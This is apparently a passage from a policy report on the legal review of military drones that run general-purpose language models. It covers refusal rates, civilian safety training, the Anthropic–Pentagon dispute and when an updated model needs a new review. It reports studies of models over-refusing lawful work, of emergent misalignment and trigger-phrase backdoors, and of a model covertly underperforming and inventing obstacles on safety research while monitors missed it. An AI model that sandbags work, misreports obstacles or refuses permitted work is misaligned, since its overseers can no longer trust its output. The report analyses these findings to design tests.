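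The comparison with human officers fails when an army fields many copies of the same model. Imagine 500 officers and 500 drones that each handle one order a day with an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Both groups average one mistake every two days. The officers' mistakes are mostly unrelated, so commanders usually hear about one before the next happens. But the drones all run the same model, so if it misreads a phrase that headquarters has just put into everyone's orders, all 500 can make the same mistake on the same morning. With the same average, the drones could in principle make no mistakes for 999 days and 500 on the thousandth. Test results that give only an average rate can't distinguish the two patterns, so testers should also look for faults that a single phrase would trigger in every copy.

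Armies also know soldiers in ways that tests of a model don't reproduce. Instructors watch recruits for months and can guess from their own experience how a frightened or tired person is likely to behave. They have no comparable experience with a model that escalates more in the tenth turn than in the first.

Learning is a harder case for both sides. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon that goes on learning in the field almost certainly can't be tested as it would need to be, but soldiers also learn throughout their service, and armies regard this as a strength. Most general-purpose models keep the same parameters while in use, but they read a growing record of their own earlier messages. The rising death tolls Drinkall reports suggest that this may be enough to change their behaviour. An army can clear the record every evening and run tests that last a day, so in this respect a model is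 easier to test than a soldier.

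## What civilian safety training does to a weapon

Before a contractor licenses a commercial model for the river drone, the developer trains it to avoid harm when used by civilians, such as students, office workers and the few who might want to build a bomb. The habits from that training remain when the contractor fine-tunes the model on military orders, and they could make the drone refuse a lawful order. They could also mislead a reviewer, because a model that won't explain how to build a bomb may still help with an unlawful attack if the request looks like ordinary planning work.

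### Harmlessness and the law of war

Civilian safety training teaches a model to treat most violence as harm. That suits a public chatbot, since very few people who ask one for help with killing have a lawful reason. IHL accepts killing in war and regulates it. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants who are asleep or retreating, and they may carry out a proportionate attack even if they expect it to kill civilians. But IHL also requires specific conduct that ordinary users rarely need from a chatbot.

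Developers differ, and they publish only part of what they train on, so the last column here is a simplification.

| Situation | Rule in IHL | What civilian safety training tends to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on enemy soldiers | Lawful unless they have surrendered or are out of action | Decline to help kill people |
| Civilians near a lawful target | Lawful only if the expected harm is not excessive and attackers take feasible precautions | Decline, or treat any civilian death as unacceptable |
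| A soldier raises both hands | Nobody may attack that soldier | Very little |
| Doubt about whether someone is a civilian | Presume that the person is a civilian | Read an unclear request generously |
| A town close to the target | Warn the inhabitants if circumstances permit | Avoid writing threats |
| Deceiving the enemy | Decoys and false radio traffic are lawful, but faking surrender in order to attack is not | Avoid deceiving people |
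| Chemical weapons | Never lawful | Decline |

The two sets of rules agree fully only on chemical weapons. On enemy soldiers and nearby civilians, the training is stricter than the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on American military rules. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. One of the wrong answers is that the attack is unlawful because no civilian death is acceptable. If the river drone's model followed that rule, it might leave a bridging vehicle off its target list because a village was nearby, even though an officer could lawfully attack the vehicle.

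Civilian safety training gives a model no useful habit for dealing with surrender. *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026), a working paper by the founder of an advocacy group, describes a hypothetical surveillance drone whose software has no category for surrender. A fighter stops and raises his hands, the software still reports him as present in the threat zone, and the operator authorises the strike. Refusal training would not have helped, because nobody asked the software for anything objectionable. A language model that condenses camera reports into one line for a busy operator could cause a similar death by leaving out the raised hands.

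Safety training teaches a model to give the user the benefit of the doubt, whereas the presumption in IHL protects the person who might be attacked. Developers want a model to assume, for example, that someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is probably trying to stay safe. A model that reads unclear requests this generously would assume that the officer had good reasons for calling lorries a target, and would not give the farmer the benefit of the doubt.

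Refusing is not always safe either, because attackers often have to act to protect civilians. Suppose an operator tells the drone in flight that there are children at the ferry landing and asks for a new route, and the model declines because the message mentions children and an attack. If the software then keeps to the old route, the refusal has put the children in danger. A model would also make an attack more dangerous for civilians if it refused to write an evacuation leaflet because the text read like a threat. Tests of how the drone behaves when it fails should therefore include refusals.

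### How often models refuse lawful military questions

Measured refusal rates run from zero to 98 per cent, and most of the difference comes from the choice of questions.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest refusal rates. The paper comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. Across 31 public models, the rate of open refusal ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The company has an interest in high figures, and choosing questions that models were likely to refuse raises the rates. The results show that refusals of legitimate questions are easy to find, but not how often an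 ordinary staff officer would encounter one.

Johns and colleagues found almost no refusals when they put 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models. They had checked the wording to keep violence out of it. Only six models refused any questions, and none refused more than nine (1.7 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused none of these questions but 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions. A reviewer who saw only one of those figures would have badly misjudged how readily the model refuses military questions.

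*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The models refused between 0.7 and 18.4 per cent of the scenarios, and the pattern of refusals had little to do with law. The three closed commercial models all refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was comparable. The same model could therefore refuse an army's requests in one theatre but not in another.

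Evasive answers are harder to count. FitzGerald and colleagues recorded a deflection when a model gave only a generic reply or changed the subject, which MiniMax M2 did for 21.3 per cent of the veterans' questions. Their software looked for deflections only in replies that contained a phrase such as "I can't", so it counted evasive replies without one as answers. These replies matter most for the drone, because the officer would see a finished target list and have no reason to suspect something was missing.

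Their results also support listing every setting in the configuration that a reviewer approves. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 per cent of the veterans' questions when it answered directly and 83.3 per cent when it reasoned first. Military fine-tuning does not necessarily reduce refusals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0 per cent, and the company's own version, fine-tuned for military use, refused 96.7 per cent.

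Civilian agencies can have this problem too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this, and the record contained no indication that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously.

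### What a harmlessness score tells a reviewer

A harmlessness score usually measures how often a model declines harmful requests from civilians. A good score shows that the developer's training worked on the kinds of request it covered, and that the model would probably decline an undisguised request to help make a nerve agent or carry out a massacre. The score does not measure whether the model can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one or notice a surrender, and a very high score may mean that the model will refuse ordinary military work.

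Li, Wang and colleagues compared refusals with the share of legal constraints that each model's plans respected. Compliance ranged from 31 per cent for the smallest model to 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all nine models, refusal and compliance rose together, with a correlation of about 0.7, so the paper's conclusion that they are "completely decoupled" goes beyond its data. The correlation arises mainly because the three smallest models scored lowest on both, and larger models have probably had more training of every kind. The link disappears among the three closed models, where GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied slightly less.

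A model that can state a rule may also fail to follow it. The best models correctly answered about 95 per cent of the questions set by Johns and colleagues, but those were multiple-choice questions about what doctrine requires, with three options each. An officer's order to the river drone doesn't mention the rule of distinction, so the model has to recognise that it applies. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, most violations occurred because the model failed to recognise the legal constraint in a scenario, and few because it ignored one it had identified.

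The reviewer should therefore not count the harmlessness score as evidence that a weapon can comply with IHL. The score belongs in the reliability section of the file, as a warning to test whether the weapon refuses lawful orders.

### The side effects of retraining

Developers can retrain a model to refuse less often, and those who sell to armed forces have an obvious reason to. This makes a reviewer's job harder because training meant to change one behavior can change others.

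The best known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

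In the same study, when the requests explained that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write it without the wider change in behaviour. The apparent purpose of the training examples seems to have mattered as much as their content. If that holds for military material, examples that explain why a target is lawful would be safer than examples that simply reward obedience. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that behaved badly only when a trigger phrase appeared, and it would have passed ordinary tests.

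Follow-up studies found that the effect was not limited to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reported it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, even very small ones. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. So a contractor who noticed the damage could probably repair it.

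None of these experiments trained a model on lawful military work. Secretly insecure code and bad medical advice wrong the user, whereas helping an officer attack a tank does not. The experiments show that a reviewer can't assume that training affects only the behaviour it targets, but they don't show that a model retrained to accept lawful orders will turn hostile.

A contractor can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, just by compressing it to run on a drone. Li, Wang and colleagues stored the parameters of three small models less precisely, which saves memory, and reran the same 136 scenarios. At the lowest precision, legal compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.5 to 14.5 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. The Qwen model's legal compliance dropped by 62 per cent but its tactical quality score by only 21 per cent, so an engineer who checked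 only whether the compressed model still planned well would have missed most of the loss of legal compliance. The exact figures deserve some caution because the models were far too weak to field and three language models did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Safety training could in principle improve a weapon if the model learned to care about harm and applied that concern sensibly in war. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training did not resemble the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in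 the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

The last result should worry a contractor who plans to train the drone's model on sample targeting problems until it passes, because the model might learn to solve those problems without learning the law. Training on the reasons behind the rules, such as why a soldier with raised hands is no longer a threat, might carry over better to an unfamiliar battlefield, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test anything military.

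Lindsey (December 2026) is less hopeful, saying in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Broad efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Betley and colleagues saw the opposite problem, in which narrow training affected behaviour much too widely. Both can be true, and nobody can yet predict which will happen in a particular case, so a reviewer can't infer from a description of a model's training how it will behave in a weapon.

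Training can also produce a reluctance that the model doesn't disclose. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities research. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which in some cases involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, and the company did not find the exact cause of the change.

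This evidence applies to weapons only by analogy. The tasks were coding exercises, the doubts concerned AI research, and nobody tested whether the model would do worse work on a patrol route or a target list. A military customer would also use a different configuration. But the possibility is serious enough to test, because it could harm people other than the enemy. If a commander relies on a drone's model to plan a flight that checks a village for civilians before an attack, and the model plans it carelessly because the request involves an attack, the commander would attack mistakenly believing the village had been properly checked.

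### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best documented dispute over limits on a military model was more about a contract than about training. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security users. According to the California court's order, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see how the department used the model, and Claude Gov's monitoring could not be used to intervene. The contract alone would not have stopped an autonomous drone from using Claude Gov, though the model's training might have led it to refuse some requests.

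In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could join the GenAI.mil portal. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that, judging by Claude's training and testing, it was not safe for either use. In an email of 15 January 2026 he wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He did not claim to know better than the military how to run operations.

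Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, or he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

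Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments like the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

The department's technical case is in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He also wrote that the company had claimed an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to a prohibited use if the department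 called them in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander cannot realistically call a supplier during an attack, so the department's objection on that point was reasonable.

The record gives little support to his other claims. Anthropic showed, and no one disputed, that it can't access a model once the department has it. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and the company must train a new one to replace it. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before use. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract that "we are very close here".

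Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August the California court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. It also found that they denied the company due process and went beyond the statute on supply chain risks. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied mainly on a loss of trust. The court left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

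On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, by two votes to one, on a designation made under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The designation that the court upheld remains in force.

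Each side has a point that matters to a weapons reviewer. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's reply that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A reviewer needs suppliers who will admit what their models can't do. If a company loses its government business for admitting this, the next one may keep quiet, leaving the reviewer without the evidence most likely to stop a bad weapon. Trump's June memorandum, which tightened the rules for AI vendors, adds to that pressure.

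Katsas's concern is close to the reviewer's own, because safety training means a developer trains a model not to do certain things, usually for good reasons and for other customers. The California court noted that the government had not explained why tests before deployment would miss such hidden tendencies. That is a fair criticism of the government's evidence, but the court may be too confident about testing, given the model that misbehaved only after a trigger phrase. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes government lawyers describing AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". If the department believes that, it has the same problem with every supplier, including those that accepted its terms.

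### Refusals as a safeguard against unlawful orders

Soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. One might want the same of a model, which doesn't fear a court martial and would refuse in every copy at once. Some evidence suggests that models can do it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi and colleagues, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of IHL, such as attacks on civilians or the use of prohibited weapons. Refusal rates were high, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a reason with 80 per cent of its refusals. An officer can check a stated reason, and a record of it would help an investigator later.

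The paper calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, since the prompts made the violation obvious. Real unlawful orders are seldom so obvious. Someone who wanted to destroy a village's food supply could ask for the schedule of the lorries that serve its market, then the narrowest point on the road, then a patrol over that point. Each request would look like ordinary planning. The model also lacks facts that legality depends on, such as whether scouts have seen soldiers unloading those lorries. Drinkall contrasts refusal tests like these, which use a model's refusals as a proxy for its respect for the law, with tests that follow its choices through a whole crisis, where most of the legal difficulty arises.

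The rarity of unlawful orders makes the problem worse. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and that a model refuses 95 per cent of unlawful orders and 2 per cent of lawful ones. In 10,000 orders it would refuse about 200 lawful ones and one unlawful one. Officers would soon learn that a refusal almost always means the model has misunderstood, and would reword any refused order, including the unlawful one, until the model complied.

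Wei and Shu object on different grounds. They count control over a model's refusals among the powers a state must keep to stay in charge of its own military decisions, which is part of their case for putting the limits in state-owned software. This makes sense for accountability, because a company's staff answer to customers and shareholders, and nobody elected them to interpret the law of war. But moving the limits to the state also removes an obstacle for a government that intends to break the law, which is when an outsider's refusal would be most valuable. Such a government could probably still get a contractor to retrain the model, though.

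Nardacci usefully separates safeguards that express a company's policy from those that help soldiers obey existing law. Recognising surrender belongs to the second kind, and he argues that a military that deliberately leaves it out when it is technically achievable should have to justify doing so. His paper is advocacy and expressly doesn't address general-purpose language models, but the distinction applies to them well. A reviewer could let the contractor remove the river drone's tendency to avoid discussing tanks, but insist on keeping a refusal to write any order that nobody be spared.

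How the model refuses matters as much as what it refuses. Before launch, it should refuse openly, give a reason, and send the order to a second officer or a lawyer, who can approve a lawful order in a minute or two, so even 200 mistaken refusals in 10,000 orders are tolerable. In flight there is no time for this, so the drone has to rely on its software limits. The legal reviewer can count the model's refusals as an extra chance of catching a flagrant crime, but should not approve a weapon that would be unlawful without them.

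### One system, tested before and after retraining

Most of these disagreements depend on how training a model to refuse less affects its compliance with IHL. Each study so far has measured only part of this. FitzGerald and colleagues compared refusals before and after military fine-tuning but did not measure compliance with the law. Li, Wang and colleagues measured legal compliance in the same small models at different levels of precision, which is close to the right design, but lowering precision compresses a model without retraining it. A direct test would run the original and retrained versions of one system's model through the same IHL scenarios, with the same instructions, tools and filters.

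The scenarios should come in pairs that differ by a single fact. In one pair, a lorry approaching the river carries either bridging equipment or a water tank for cattle. In another, a soldier is either lifting a weapon or raising empty hands. A model is applying the rule only if it treats the two scenarios in a pair differently. If it refuses both, it has learned to avoid the subject, and if it attacks both, it has learned to obey.

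Testing both models on the same scenarios also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the original model proposes something unlawful in 30 of 1,000 scenarios and the retrained one in 45. If each model had been given a different set of scenarios, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. With the same set, testers can see which results changed. If retraining removed unlawful proposals in 10 scenarios and introduced them in 25, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

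Refusals need careful scoring, because a model can't propose an unlawful strike in a scenario it refuses to discuss. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 25 of the 136 scenarios that Li, Wang and colleagues gave it. If a retrained version answered all 136, its violation rate might rise just because it had attempted harder scenarios. Testers should compare the two versions on the scenarios that both answered, and report the newly answered ones separately.

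Two more tests would cover the side effects. Asking a few hundred questions unrelated to war would reveal the kind of general change that Betley and colleagues found. Testers should also give each version the same planning task twice, described once as flood relief and once as preparation for an attack, and compare the quality of the work. This design, borrowed from OpenAI, would detect a model that does the military version badly without saying so.

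An army can't run this test without the original model, which the developer may not want to release. Contracts should require the developer to supply it. Anthropic already does something similar with Fable and Mythos, so supplying two versions is possible.

The reviewer could act on any of the likely results. If the retrained model answers more lawful orders and breaks the law no more often, the old refusals were mostly a nuisance and losing them is no reason to reject the drone. If it does worse on scenarios that both versions answered, retraining has damaged its judgement and the contractor should start again from the original. If the new violations are all in scenarios that the original refused, the original already had gaps in its grasp of the law that the refusals hid, and an officer should write the target descriptions in those scenarios.

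## When a changed model needs a new review

If the contractor retrains the river drone's model after the army has approved the drone, the lawyers may or may not have to review it again. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, but the Protocol does not specify how much a state can change an approved weapon before it counts as new. Governments and scholars have devised their own tests, which give different answers about the same software update.

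### Four legal tests

Lawand's guide for the ICRC lists two kinds of altered weapon that need a review. One is an existing weapon "modified in a way that alters its function". The other is a weapon that has "already passed a legal review but that is subsequently modified", with no condition about function. Taken literally, the second category would require a new review of an approved rifle if it were fitted with a new sling.

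The guide also recommends a new review when "new evidence comes to light on the operational performance or effects" of a weapon, even after purchase. Belgium's procedure has a similar rule for new information, and Norway's has one for a significant change of circumstances. Under a rule like this, a commander's report that dust causes errors in a gun-carrying vehicle could reopen the review even if the vehicle had not been modified.

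The British test is broader than one based on function. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), lawyers conduct a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. A drone that learns to recognise tanks in fog gains capability even though its function stays the same. When a platform gets a new component, the lawyers also consider whether the component affects the whole platform enough to require a review of it. If they decide no review is needed, they record the decision as a "non-review".

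Buchan holds that an altered weapon is new only after a material change, and concludes that reviews need not continue through a weapon's life. For example, he would require a review if software that passively defends a state's own networks gained the ability to pursue attackers on theirs, but not if engineers made an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. He cites the ICRC guide and the British document in support, but "any change" in capability is a much lower threshold than his.

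His position is closer to the Tallinn Manual's, which Vestner and Borgesano describe in their Lieber Institute article on war algorithms. Under the manual, a cyber weapon needs a new review after "significant changes", but not after minor ones that don't alter its operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano would use the same standard for AI, but concede that significant and minor changes are hard to tell apart in practice.

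Australia has moved away from a test of this kind. An earlier Australian Department of Defence rule required a legal review of any "new or materially modified" weapon before it entered service. The department's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, extends the review of an autonomous weapon "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use".

The newest Australian text is a little weaker. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which covers frontier models, tells staff to get legal advice throughout the life of AI in a weapon system on whether and when it needs a review. The advice could be that no review is needed. More usefully, the policy makes a named official accountable for each AI system at every stage. That official must document the system's risks and limits and pass them on to the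 next accountable official, so a specific person should notice an update.

### How a fielded model changes

The army or its contractor makes many of the changes. The contractor may replace the drone's model with the vendor's latest version, or fine-tune the current one on reports from the river to teach it local place names. Somebody may reword the standing instructions or give the model a new tool, such as a live count of bridge traffic. An officer tired of confirming strikes may ask for a looser filter on the labels that let the drone attack without confirmation. Engineers may compress the model to fit a smaller computer.

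If the planning software sends each order to the vendor's servers, the vendor can also change the model, its filters and any hidden instructions overnight. Some of these changes will be repairs the army wants, but a reviewer can't apply any legal test to a change nobody has reported, which is why the American ban on secret modification matters.

An army that runs its own copy of the model avoids most of this problem. It also keeps the model when the vendor retires an old version, although it can still lose the model for political reasons. The Pentagon got six months, or about 26 weeks, to phase out Anthropic's products. For a weapon that took 20 weeks to test, that would leave about six weeks to choose another model, install it and fix any problems the tests found.

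The last kind of change happens without anyone deciding to make it, when a system learns in use. Each drone may learn something different, so an army with 500 drones could end up with 500 slightly different weapons. Most general-purpose models don't learn this way.

If a drone does learn, the reviewer has to approve in advance everything it could plausibly learn before the next review, because a later review can't prevent behaviour that has already happened. That is realistic only if the drone's learning is tightly limited. For example, the drone might be allowed to learn which angle gives its camera the clearest picture, but not to shorten the time it spends checking a vehicle before it attacks.

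The table applies the four tests to the river drone. For the ICRC test, it uses the condition about function, because the other wording would require a new review after every modification.

| Change to the river drone | ICRC guide (altered function) | UK Ministry of Defence | Buchan | Australian Department of Defence, with the 2024 guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version, same task | No | Yes, if capability changes | Only if the effect is material | Yes, in service |
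| Retraining on local data | No | Yes, because better performance is the aim | Only if the effect is material | Yes, in service |
| Reworded instructions | No | Only if use or capability changes | Probably not | Yes, in service |
| New tool | Yes, if it adds a function | Yes | Yes, if it adds a function | Yes, in service |
| Looser filter on labels | Probably, because the drone can attack new kinds of target alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, in service |
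| Compression for a smaller computer | No | Yes, if capability falls | Probably not, unless tests show a material effect | Yes, in service |
| Vendor's change on its own servers | As for the same change made by the army | As for the same change made by the army | As for the same change made by the army | Yes, if anyone notices |
| Withdrawal of the old version | Depends on the replacement | Depends on the replacement | Depends on the replacement | Yes, for the replacement |
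| Learning in use | No, unless function changes | Yes, once capability changes | Only after a material change | Yes, in service |

The tests mostly give the same result for new tools and looser filters, which visibly change what the drone can do. They give different results when the drone keeps the same task but may perform it differently, as with most updates to a general-purpose model. The Australian test always requires a new review, whatever the size of the change, but that review may be no more than a short conversation with a lawyer.

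The British non-review is the most useful tool for a busy office. A one-page note on each update could record what changed, what the tests found and why the lawyer thought no review was due. It would take about an hour to write, and an investigator could later use it to see who knew what.

### Small changes with large effects

The contractor might make Buchan's drone lighter by fitting a smaller computer and compressing the language model to run on it. Li, Wang and colleagues found that compression can make a small model lose most of its compliance with the law. Buchan would presumably agree that such a loss was material, but if the contractor described the change only as a weight reduction that saves fuel, a lawyer who read nothing else would have no reason to ask for a test.

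New versions of a model can also get worse at particular tasks, or behave differently. The best-known measurements are old. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code.

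Those models are long obsolete, and a human reader could easily ignore the formatting marks. But the river drone's software is built to read a bare list of labels, places and times. If a new version of the model began each answer with a polite sentence, the software might reject the list or read part of the sentence as a condition. Testing how well the model applies the law would not reveal this problem.

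A newer version can also have a fault that nobody knew to look for in the old one. For example, a tester who only repeated the questions that had troubled GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed GPT-6 Astra's poorer work on safety research. Neither this comparison nor the one from 2023 involved a weapon, so they don't show how often an update would make a target description unlawful.

All the legal tests except Australia's depend on knowing what a change does, and usually only testing can establish whether a change is material or alters capability. A rule that requires testing only after a material change is therefore circular. The size of the technical change is not a reliable substitute for testing, because a contractor could replace the whole model with little effect on the drone, or change one sentence in its instructions from "exclude civilian vehicles" to "exclude civilian vehicles where possible"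 and put the farmer back in danger.

A better rule would require engineers to rerun the stored test orders after every change, however small, and call in the lawyers if the results cross a threshold set in the original approval. The threshold could be a number of additional unlawful descriptions, or a single error of a kind that the earlier version never made. Reviewers would then spend their time on updates that changed the drone's behaviour, whatever the contractor called them.

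The engineers should compare each update with the last version that the lawyers fully reviewed, not with the one just before it. Suppose the reviewed version made four unlawful descriptions in 400 orders, and the approval allows two more. If each update adds two and the engineers compare it only with its predecessor, ten updates will raise the total from 4 to 24 (6 per cent) without anyone consulting a lawyer. The second update would exceed the limit if they compared it with the reviewed version.

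### A new version every eight weeks

Vendors do not wait for testing to finish before they release new versions. Suppose a vendor releases a new version of the drone's model every 8 weeks, and a full test campaign takes 20 weeks. If the army starts testing version 1 on its release day, versions 2 and 3 will come out in weeks 8 and 16, before the army approves version 1 in week 20.

If the army then tests the newest version available, it starts on version 3, which is four weeks old, and approves it in week 40, the week version 6 appears. If the army continues this way, it will test two of every five versions, and the version in service will always be between 20 and 44 weeks old. Running several campaigns at once would help, but the army would need up to three test teams.

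A state has three ways to avoid a full review every time the vendor updates the model. It can keep using the approved version and ignore later ones. It can retest only part of the system after each update. Or its reviewer can approve a range of changes in advance, so that an update within that range needs only a short acceptance test.

To compare them, suppose the 20 weeks consist of 2 weeks of computer-run tests, 4 weeks in which officers write and mark new orders, and 14 weeks of live flights.

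| Approach | Testing after each update | Age of the version in service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze for a year | None | 20 to 72 weeks | Known faults stay, and the enemy can study them |
| Retest in part | 7 weeks | 7 to 15 weeks | Can miss rare new faults |
| Approve a range in advance | 2 weeks | 2 to 10 weeks | Only as good as the limits and tests in the approval |

**Partial retesting** here means all of the computer-run tests, all of the new orders and one week of flights. The other 13 weeks can defensibly be left out because they mostly test the airframe, the camera and the recogniser, which a new language model doesn't alter. The remaining week shows whether the parts still work together, and would reveal a change in formatting.

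All of the model's own tasks need retesting after an update, including those the update wasn't meant to affect. Even the full set of 400 test orders can miss rare new faults. A fault that affected one order in 1,000 would go undetected about two times in three.

**Approval in advance** raises a legal question because Article 36 requires a state to determine whether the use of a weapon would be prohibited, and the version being approved does not exist yet. Armies already do something similar with ammunition, where lawyers review a type of shell and inspectors then accept any batch that meets the specification. The comparison is only partly reassuring because a shell's weight and dimensions largely determine how it will fly, while a model's test results are only a sample of its behaviour. The state could meet its duty if the reviewer has good grounds to conclude that every version within the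 approved range would be lawful in its expected use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a working precedent. Since December 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. In guidance on AI devices that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for

- a description of the planned modifications;
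- a protocol for retraining, testing and releasing them;
- and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. For example, a manufacturer whose software reads chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new make of scanner, and promise not to release the new version if it misses more tumours than the old one. Changes outside the plan may need a new application, and the plan can't change what the device is for.

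A plan like that would suit the drone's recogniser almost unchanged. The reviewer could approve retraining on pictures of new bridging vehicles, as long as the new version made no more mistakes about buses and lorries than the approved one. The language model is harder because its vendor decides what to modify and may not disclose it, so the army can't describe the changes in advance. It can only describe what must stay the same. The approval might cover any later version of the model, provided that

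- the list of labels the drone may attack without confirmation, and the software that enforces it, stay as they are;
- the model still can't change a target description in flight;
- the new version passes the stored orders within the limit on additional errors, along with a fresh set that the contractor has never seen;
- and the army can go back to the previous version within an hour.

A new tool, a longer list of labels or a move to another theatre would fall outside the range the review covered, so the weapon would go back to the reviewer.

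This works for the drone because most of the protection comes from software limits that apply to any version of the model. It would work badly for a planning assistant that writes three pages of prose, because no comparable limits constrain its output. An army will have to retest such an assistant each time it updates the model.

The precedent also has two features that an army would lack. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer, while a weapons reviewer usually works for the ministry that wants the update. And doctors often learn later whether a patient had a tumour, so errors are discovered, but an army may never find out what a burnt-out lorry was carrying. Somebody outside the drone project should therefore hold the test orders and have the power to stop an update.

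Advance approval would also fit some legal tests better than others. Buchan could easily accept it, since a change within the range would by design not be material. In Britain, an update that improved the drone's capability would still seem to need another review, though perhaps only a short one that refers back to the original. The Australian approach would require the army to keep monitoring the drone even if every update passed.

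### What freezing costs against an adapting enemy

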